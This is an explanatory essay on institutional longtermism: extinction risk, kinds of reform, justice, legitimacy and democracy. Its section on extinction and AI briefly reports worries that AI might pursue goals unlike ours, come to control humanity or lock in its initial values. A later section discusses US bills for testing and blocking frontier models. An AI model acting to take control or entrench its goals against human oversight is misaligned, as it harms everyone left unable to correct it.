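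The other premise is that the risk of extinction will fall sharply if we get through the next century or so, a period longtermists call the *time of perils*. To show why this matters, we can use invented figures to compare how many centuries humanity can expect to survive, including this one, in two cases. In the first, the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. In the second, it is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in each century after that.

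| Risk in later centuries | Expected centuries survived | Expected centuries if we remove all risk this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 800 | 1,000 | 200 |

If the risk never falls, making this century perfectly safe gains only one century on average, however low the risk is. With a constant risk *r* per century, humanity can expect (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, or 1/*r* if we remove this century's risk, a difference of exactly 1. An extra century would greatly benefit the people who lived in it, but it would not make the next million years the main reason for acting.

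Individual longtermists need the same two premises to defend full longtermism, so doubts about them do not favour individuals over institutions. Medium longtermism needs neither premise. An institution that improves people's lives over the next thousand years, provided that humanity survives, does good whether or not extra lives make the world better and whether or not the risk of extinction later falls. But medium longtermism needs benefits that persist for centuries, so it relies more heavily on the contested evidence about persistence than the case for preventing extinction does, since extinction would last without anybody having to maintain it.

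### Kinds of longtermist reform

The 2022 working paper distinguishes approaches to reform in two ways. *Targeted* reform aims at a particular long-term outcome or threat, while *broad* reform aims to improve the general conditions for a good future, such as a society's values or how its government makes decisions. *Urgent* reform aims to set up institutions with good long-term effects as soon as possible. *Patient* reform seeks good institutions in the long run, even if they take a long time to achieve. The two distinctions are independent, and the first is a spectrum from targeted to broad.

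| | Targeted | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | Set up institutions to prepare for pandemics now | Appoint ombudspeople for future generations, or resist the erosion of democracy |
| **Patient** | Work towards an ideally just society | Make institutions better at improving |

Barrett's proposal for progressiveness is therefore patient and broad, and he disagrees with ideal theory about which kind of patient reform to pursue. Targeted reform is more attractive the more confident we are about what will help. Urgent reform is more attractive if we live at what some philosophers call the *hinge of history*, a time when people have unusual influence over everything that follows. Schmidt and Barrett encourage work on all four combinations of patient or urgent and broad or targeted reform.

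Proposals to represent future generations are mostly broad, in that they don't target any one threat. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, defend such reforms on the ground that future people matter as much as we do and will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one. John (2019), in *Institutions for future generations*, listed 33 possible institutions and policies, some modest and some utopian. One would give each voter an extra ballot to cast on behalf of future generations. John assessed the proposals partly by how easily people with short-term interests could take them over. This is a serious worry for the extra ballot, since a voter could use it to vote for her own interests twice.

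These proposals also fit awkwardly with Barrett's emphasis on experiments. A country could try the extra ballot and see within a few elections whether it changed what politicians promised or how much they invested, but it would take centuries to see whether it had helped people living that far in the future. Reformers would have to judge it by short-term signs of success, and they would need some reason to think those signs are linked to long-term benefits.

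### Extinction and AI

Schmidt has said that he gradually shifted his research towards topics where he could contribute to such problems. In an interview for UKrant's *Andreas Schmidt takes the long view*, he mentioned the worry that AI might surpass human intelligence while pursuing different goals from ours, or might come to control humanity. He described himself as a political philosopher who wants institutions that hold up in a crisis.

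In their chapter, Schmidt and Barrett discuss AI mainly as a possible cause of lock-in. A very powerful AI system might help a dictator keep power, or might preserve whatever goals or values it had at the start. They conclude that it would be crucial to have good institutions and values when lock-in happened. This supports urgent reform, because improvements that arrive after lock-in may be useless. Patient reformers also have reason to worry about timing, since a society that is slowly getting better at improving might lose the ability to change before it has improved much.

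Reducing these risks may require more central authority. No country can control a pandemic or a dangerous technology alone, so effective action probably requires international coordination. But a world authority strong enough to stop a dangerous project anywhere might also be strong enough to become a lasting tyranny, with no rival state to resist it or show its subjects an alternative. Schmidt and Barrett ask how much centralization longtermists should favour, and what kind, but do not answer. They list AI governance among the subjects political philosophers could contribute to, but they do not propose rules for AI companies or work out how a regulator should operate.

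### Learning from failure requires surviving it

Barrett's approach to reform faces a special difficulty here because it depends on correcting mistakes, and no one would survive to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. A permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad for learning, since people might recognize the failure but be unable to fix it.

Having many centres of decision making can make the problem worse. The value of parallel experiments depends on failures staying local. If twenty countries try different school systems, a failure mostly harms the country where it happens, and the other nineteen can learn from it. But if twenty countries each allow a risky technology under different rules, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

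Barrett's limits on experiments help to some extent. Barrett rules out imposing severe risks on people who have not accepted them, and wants societies to be reluctant to adopt policies that are hard to reverse. A reformer who respects these limits will not risk human survival just to learn from an experiment.

But the limits do not specify how small a risk must be to be acceptable, and a reformer who refused any chance of disaster could do almost nothing. Even inaction can be dangerous, since a government can expose people to risk by leaving a technology unregulated. It can also do so by blocking a technology that might have prevented a pandemic. The limits can even count against both options in the same decision, if allowing a dangerous technology and creating an authority powerful enough to stop it would each be hard to undo.

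Reformers must therefore get more of their evidence before a disaster, from small trials, near misses and tests in isolated conditions. This is difficult because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the conditions that help a society learn about a technology's risks are in tension with those that help it control them. People often understand a technology best after it has spread, when it is hardest to restrict.

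They must also rely on forecasts, and Barrett distrusts long-term ones. His doubts are less damaging here than for ideal theory, because the necessary forecast can cover a short period. If a technology might cause extinction within ten years, we do not need to predict the following thousand to know that the effect would last. But we must estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a good record of forecasting elections or wars may not help much.

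### The AI bills before Congress

The regulation of *frontier AI*, the most capable AI systems, offers a current test of these ideas, though Barrett does not apply them to it himself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that were before the United States Congress on 4 December 2026 and had not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

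The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organizations for testing.

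Tests before release do well by Barrett's standards because they can reveal a failure while someone can still prevent it. The power to block a model also keeps options open, since a regulator that wrongly delays a model can approve it later, but a company cannot recall one after people have downloaded copies. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Companies can learn from liability to avoid ordinary harms, but it cannot compensate anybody after an extinction, and it may do little to deter a company that would go bankrupt long before it paid for a lesser catastrophe.

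None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the policy publication Policy Gradients. Leaving stronger laws in place lets states try stricter rules and learn from one another, which is close to what defenders of polycentricity recommend. It also suits the risk better than unrestricted variety would, because a federal minimum limits the danger one permissive state can create for the others, though it would not limit what other countries allow.

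The timetable of the SAFE AI Act is weaker. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out. These include a power to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight of development. A delay gives a new regulator time to prepare and would do little harm for most reforms, but here the rules could arrive after the developments they were supposed to slow down.

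A reformer following Barrett would also want to know how Congress could correct the regulator if it blocked too much or came under the control of the companies it supervised. The power to stop a dangerous model is useful only while the people who hold it use it well. A law that made this power hard to remove would repeat, on a smaller scale, the problem of central authority that Schmidt and Barrett leave unresolved.

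## Whether concern for the distant future conflicts with justice, legitimacy and democracy

The case for institutional longtermism rests on a duty to do good, and many political philosophers rank that duty below other duties. Rawls called justice the first virtue of social institutions. If he was right, injustice could rule out a policy even if it would benefit trillions of people. A policy might also be just and beneficial but illegitimate, because citizens never agreed to it, or undemocratic, because they would vote against it.

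### Whether justice comes before doing good

In *Social Beneficence*, Barrett finds no good reason to put justice first. Some philosophers say that a state may force people to act justly but not to be charitable. Yet most of us think it permissible to force a bystander to rescue a drowning child, which is a standard example of beneficence. States also force people to pay for clean air and national defence, and Allen Buchanan has argued that this can be permissible even if nobody has a right to those goods.

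Others say that duties of justice are *perfect*, meaning we must always fulfil them, while duties of beneficence leave us some choice about when and how to help. Following Robert Goodin, Barrett replies that the form of a duty does not determine its strength. Suppose you are on your way to a meeting you promised to attend, and a billionaire offers to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stop to chat. Barrett thinks you should stop, even though only the person you keep waiting would have grounds for complaint. If a million dollars seems too little, we can raise the sum.

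Rights are a harder case. Robert Nozick treated them as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, but even he left open an exception for moral catastrophes. Many other matters of justice do not work this way. For example, a slightly less fair distribution of income might be worth accepting for a large gain in welfare.

Barrett doubts that justice outweighs beneficence in most actual cases. He cites estimates that saving the life of someone in extreme poverty costs about $4,500, while the United States government will spend about $10 million to save one American life. That $10 million could save more than 2,000 people abroad. Philosophers have long debated whether rich countries owe this help as a matter of justice, but Barrett thinks that, either way, the stakes are high enough to affect how those countries design their institutions.

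Barrett also rejects the idea that institutions should handle justice and leave beneficence to individuals. People acting alone tend to put off helping, and two of them may help the same person while someone else gets no help. An institution can coordinate their efforts.

These arguments show that nobody can settle a conflict between beneficence and justice merely by pointing out that justice favours one option. They do not show that beneficence usually wins, so a libertarian who gives property rights great weight could accept them and still reject most of the policies Barrett favours.

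### The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument

Schmidt and Barrett adapt a more ambitious argument from Greaves and MacAskill:

1. When very large amounts of good or harm are at stake, they largely determine which institutions we should choose, because they outweigh most other moral considerations.
2. When we choose between institutions that significantly affect the long-term future in expectation, very large amounts of good or harm are at stake.
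3. So in those choices, the amounts of good or harm largely determine which institutions we should choose.

The first premise is plausible because most people accept that a government may override some ordinary rights in an emergency, such as a war or a natural disaster. But in those cases the danger is usually plain and the government has a fair chance of reducing it. The second premise concerns stakes *in expectation*, so it is open to the worry about fanaticism. Someone could accept that a government may seize houses to stop a flood, but not for a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

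Another objection comes from moral views on which many small claims cannot add up to outweigh a large one. According to T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and we must compare their objections one at a time, so a hundred headaches never outweigh a death. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, applies this view to a choice between two treatments. A cheap pill would remove a 0.005 percent risk of death from each of 100 million people, saving 5,000 lives in expectation. An expensive treatment would almost certainly save one dying man, Arthur. If we compare claims one at a time, Arthur's is far stronger than anybody else's. Curran argues that long-term policies resemble the pill because they improve each future person's prospects only slightly.

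A contractualist could instead consider the people who will actually die without the pill. If the risks are independent, there will be about 5,000 of them, each with as strong a claim as Arthur. But Curran points out that this reply does not work for most global catastrophes, because the risks are not independent. An asteroid, for example, either hits everyone or misses everyone, so we cannot predict that about 5,000 people will die. Each of the 100 million possible victims then has a claim that we must discount almost to nothing.

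This reasoning seems to have implausible implications. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of killing a city of 10 million people, and the government can either protect the city or treat one dying patient. Contractualism seems to require treating the patient. Curran agrees that this would be hard to accept, and suggests judging a disaster prevention programme as a whole instead of project by project. If the 0.05 percent risk were annual, and a programme covered 100 such cities for 50 years, the chance of at least one eruption would be about 92 percent, so the government could expect to save actual people.

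Curran doubts that we can defend work on global catastrophes in the same way. Whether we can depends on how large the risks are and how far institutions can reduce them. Toby Ord, whose estimate Barrett cites, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or some other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects) at one in six over the next century. If he is roughly right, and governments could remove much of that risk, each person's claim to protection would be substantial.

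Other critics give less weight to people who might never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. Barrett argues that this is hard to maintain. Suppose someone could have no child, a child with a fairly happy life, or the same child with a very happy life. If neutrality means that having the child is exactly as good as having no child, then the two lives are equally good, since each is exactly as good as no child. But the very happy life is better for the child and worse for nobody.

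Narveson's defenders can say instead that we cannot compare creating a happy person with not creating one. Barrett replies that adding happy people could then cancel out an improvement, so that the two changes together would be no better than doing nothing. He admits that these questions are complicated, but the case for medium longtermism survives even if Narveson is right.

### Who extinction would wrong

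A *directed duty* is one that we owe to someone in particular, whom we wrong if we break it. Duties of justice are usually directed, but duties of beneficence need not be. If we left our descendants under a permanent tyranny, they could complain that we had treated them unjustly. But if humanity died out, there would be no descendants to complain. Barrett concludes that preserving humanity for the sake of future generations is a matter of beneficence, not justice.

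An obvious reply is that extinction would usually wrong the last generation by killing it. Barrett thinks this captures only part of what is at stake. Justice might require governments to reduce the risk only to a level tolerable for people now alive, which could still be far too high if we also count everyone who might live later. Some measures would make little sense for the sake of the living alone, such as a fail-safe to keep a disaster that killed nearly everyone from ending in extinction.

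Directed duties to future people are hard to establish even when it is certain that future people will exist. Large policies affect who has children and when, so the people who live under a bad policy might never have been born under a better one. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy harmed them. This is the *non-identity problem*. Many philosophers still think we owe it to future people not to create them in conditions where they won't have enough or where others will violate their rights. But on many theories, we owe them only this minimum. On others, we owe distributive justice only to people with whom we share coercive institutions or exchange benefits, and those ties weaken over time.

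Schmidt and Barrett suggest several ways justice and longtermism might nevertheless align. Preparing for pandemics protects disadvantaged people today, because pandemics tend to harm them most. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that most work on catastrophic risks would pass the ordinary cost-benefit tests of rich countries even if we counted only people now alive. Just institutions may also be better at improving, for the reasons Barrett and Buchanan give.

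We may also have undirected duties to promote justice. If you could press a button to end injustice in a distant country, it seems you should, whether or not you owe its people anything in particular. But if this duty extends to the far future, it has strange implications. If we must minimize injustice, extinction would be the surest way. If we must maximize total justice, we would have a reason to create more people, although nobody thinks a country is more just simply because it is larger. The appeal to present people avoids these puzzles, but it supports only as much protection as present people's interests can justify.

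Equality and freedom conflict less clearly with longtermism, because we can value them for future people too. Cowen argues that growth matters far more than equality in the long run because it compounds. Schmidt and Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies probably emit less greenhouse gas and are harder for an elite to capture. Nick Bostrom describes a sharper conflict over freedom. If people could make weapons of mass destruction in their gardens, preventing disaster might require mass surveillance. On a *republican* view, however, we are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power over us, so present generations may already dominate later ones. Free societies may also be less likely to lock in mistaken values. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that longtermists neglect how institutions steer societies and underestimate what ordinary liberal institutions can do for the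 far future.

### The right to rule

A government is *legitimate* if it has the right to rule, which at least makes its use of power permissible. Whether a government is legitimate is a separate question from whether its policies are good, since someone may know exactly how a country should spend its money and still have no right to decide.

On one theory, a government is legitimate only if the people it governs consent to it. Few citizens have agreed to make sacrifices for people thousands of years away, though few have expressly agreed to most of what their governments do. On a second theory, legitimacy comes from fair democratic procedures, but voters may not choose long-term policies. On a third, a government must be able to justify its laws to all reasonable people in light of their different values, and some reasonable people deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist.

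Perhaps present people already support more protection for future people than the law provides. Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter, whose survey Schmidt and Barrett cite, found that most legal professionals and laypeople think the law can and should protect future people much more than it does. This evidence is useful but tentative, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a general aim in a survey and might still vote against a tax to pay for it.

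Ross Mittiga proposes a more radical solution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people accepted powers that would normally have been illegitimate. He argues that governments may likewise use exceptional powers against climate change if the danger is great enough. Longtermists could extend this argument to other threats, but Schmidt and Barrett think most theorists would resist it. Many believe a government can lose legitimacy by acting very badly, but few believe it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. A state of emergency for the sake of the distant future might also never end, since there would always be a distant future to protect. That would give rulers a lasting excuse to hold on to power, which is one of the outcomes longtermists most want to prevent.

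Tyler John argues that governments may have to justify themselves to future people as well as present ones. He holds that rulers owe the ruled a justification because of some relation between them, such as coercion or domination, and that the same relation holds between us and later generations. If so, a government could lose legitimacy by ignoring the future. Ludvig Beckman replies that we do not rule future people, because they can change or repeal our laws.

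Beckman's reply works well for ordinary legislation but is less convincing for a regime that nobody can remove or for irreparable environmental damage. He could answer that damaging someone's world is not the same as ruling them. Even if John is right, future people cannot consent to anything we do now, so a government would have to guess what they would accept.

### Governing under moral uncertainty

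In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) examine the third theory of legitimacy more closely, although they avoid the word "legitimacy" and ask only which laws governments may enforce. They consider whether a government that does not know which moral theory is correct should enforce only the laws it can justify to every reasonable person. They suggest counting people as reasonable when there is a significant chance that they are right.

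Such a government makes a *moral false positive* if it enforces a law that it should not, and a *moral false negative* if it fails to enforce a law that it should. A rule against enforcing any law that a reasonable person rejects makes false positives less likely and false negatives more likely. To defend the rule, we need some reason to worry more about false positives.

Barrett and Schmidt give four reasons to care whether laws are publicly justified. A reasonable person's objection is some evidence that a law is wrong. The philosophers who think public justification matters in itself might be right, and no plausible theory treats it as bad in itself. Many theories also include a presumption against coercion, and none includes a presumption in favour of it. Finally, the standard for public justification can be low, so that a law meets it if everyone thinks the law is better than having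 no law at all.

They illustrate the low standard with two reasonable people who disagree about three possible laws. We can show the calculation with invented scores of 10 for a great law, 5 for an acceptable one and −100 for a disaster, assuming each person is equally likely to be right.

| Option | First person's score | Second person's score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | −100 | −100 | −100 |
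| Law 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Law 2 | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Law 3 | −100 | 10 | −45 |

The government should choose Law 1, although neither person thinks it is the best. It is also the only law that both think is better than nothing, so the low standard and the cautious choice lead to the same law here.

Concern for the distant future can conflict with legitimacy when people disagree about who matters morally. Some reasonable people think animals have no moral status and would reject a heavy tax on meat. But even someone who thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that factory farming is wrong should worry about it, since it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. Similar conflicts arise over people in the far future. Barrett and Schmidt could avoid the problem by calling the objectors unreasonable, but they decline to, because philosophers take the objectors' views seriously.

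They instead weaken the rule, so that reasonable people's rejection of a law is a weighty reason against enforcing it, but one that very high stakes can outweigh. The reason is stronger when more people object or when they object more strongly. This gives a longtermist government some room to act against reasonable objections, but it does not settle who should judge whether the stakes are high enough. The method also requires comparing how much is at stake according to quite different moral theories, which some philosophers think is impossible. And if the number of future people is large enough, even a tiny chance that they matter could outweigh every objection, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

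### Who belongs to the electorate

People defend democracy both for the procedure itself, for example because it gives citizens an equal say (an *intrinsic* defence), and for its results (an *instrumental* defence). Most theorists accept both defences. John Halstead argues that nearly all major theories of democracy imply that we should use whatever procedure works best when the stakes are very high. If he is right, and the distant future always raises the stakes that high, the case for democracy in long-term decisions would depend entirely on its results.

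Those who resist this conclusion have to decide who should get an equal say. One popular answer is everyone whose interests a decision affects, and another is everyone it binds or coerces. Future people seem to qualify under both answers, which would make it undemocratic to ignore them. But the non-identity problem casts doubt on whether our decisions affect them in the relevant sense, and Beckman's argument on whether our laws bind them.

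Future people also cannot vote, so someone alive today would have to speak for them. *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* proposes a futures assembly whose members would have explicit incentives to promote future generations' interests. These incentives would partly replace the threat of losing an election, but someone would still have to judge how well the members had done.

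### Whether democracies serve the future well

Elections encourage politicians to think about the next few years. In a report for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues describe short-term bias in many political systems. They examine possible remedies, including constitutional provisions for future generations and independent oversight bodies.

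Authoritarian governments do not seem to serve the long term better than democracies do. Their environmental records are poor, as even Mittiga acknowledges. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals. Roman Krznaric, who made it, found a strong positive correlation between democracy and what he calls intergenerational solidarity. Schmidt and Barrett also cite research linking democracy to economic growth, better health and fewer wars, especially between democracies.

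This evidence favours democracy, but much of it is correlational. Most rich countries are democracies, so wealth may explain part of the difference. The evidence also covers decades rather than millennia, and a government could do well on all these measures while preparing badly for a rare catastrophe.

A theoretical argument for democracy comes from the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which concerns voters who choose independently between a right and a wrong answer. If each of three voters is right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. If each voter is right with probability only 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352. The majority is therefore more reliable than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable when each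 is more likely to be wrong.

The long-term effects of policies are so hard to judge that ordinary voters might be right less than half the time, which would favour leaving the decision to experts. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that experts may not be much better, in which case we might do well to rely on large and diverse groups. For instance, a majority of five experts who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 68 percent of the time, while a majority of 1,001 citizens who are each right 52 percent of the time is right about 90 percent of the time. But this works only if the citizens are at least slightly better than chance and do not all make the same mistakes.

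Porter and Gibbons draw a less democratic conclusion from our ignorance. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Porter and Gibbons argue that these people would care greatly about existential risk and, because nobody knows which political system minimizes it, would reject democracy as a requirement of justice and leave room for at least some non-democratic systems. But experimenting with non-democratic systems is unusually risky, because rulers who do not answer to voters can refuse to end the experiment.

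### A charge of incompatibility

In a response to the chapter posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutional longtermism and democracy are incompatible. They claim longtermist institutions would need to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, give authority to experts, resist pressure from voters and put future people's interests above present people's. In a democracy, by contrast, officials regularly face re-election, later majorities can reverse earlier decisions, rulers answer to people who live alongside them, and the future stays open to debate.

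In their *Substitution Test*, Gregory and Maheshwari replace these democratic features one at a time. For example, a council for future generations might have members appointed for life, and changing a safety law might require 90 percent support. They think a country that made all the replacements could still hold elections but would no longer be a democracy. They allow that giving up democracy might be worthwhile, but want longtermists to admit that they would be giving it up.

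A commenter on the essay replied that longtermists might like these features but do not need them. A policy that an ordinary majority can repeal may still do a lot of good. Supporters of animal welfare might also like laws that 90 percent of voters could not overturn, but nobody concludes that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. The reply seems right about the view that Schmidt and Barrett define, which does not imply that future interests must always take priority or that experts should rule.

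Still, as Gregory and Maheshwari point out, the more firmly a law protects long-term policies from impatient voters, the harder it is for anyone to correct a mistake in them. Barrett's argument for making institutions better at improving gives longtermists a reason to prefer laws that people can change. The voters of 2075 are future people too, and they will probably know more than we do about what would help those who come after them. Entrenchment is easier to defend when it is narrow and prevents something that would deprive later generations of any choice, such as extinction or a dictatorship they could not remove.
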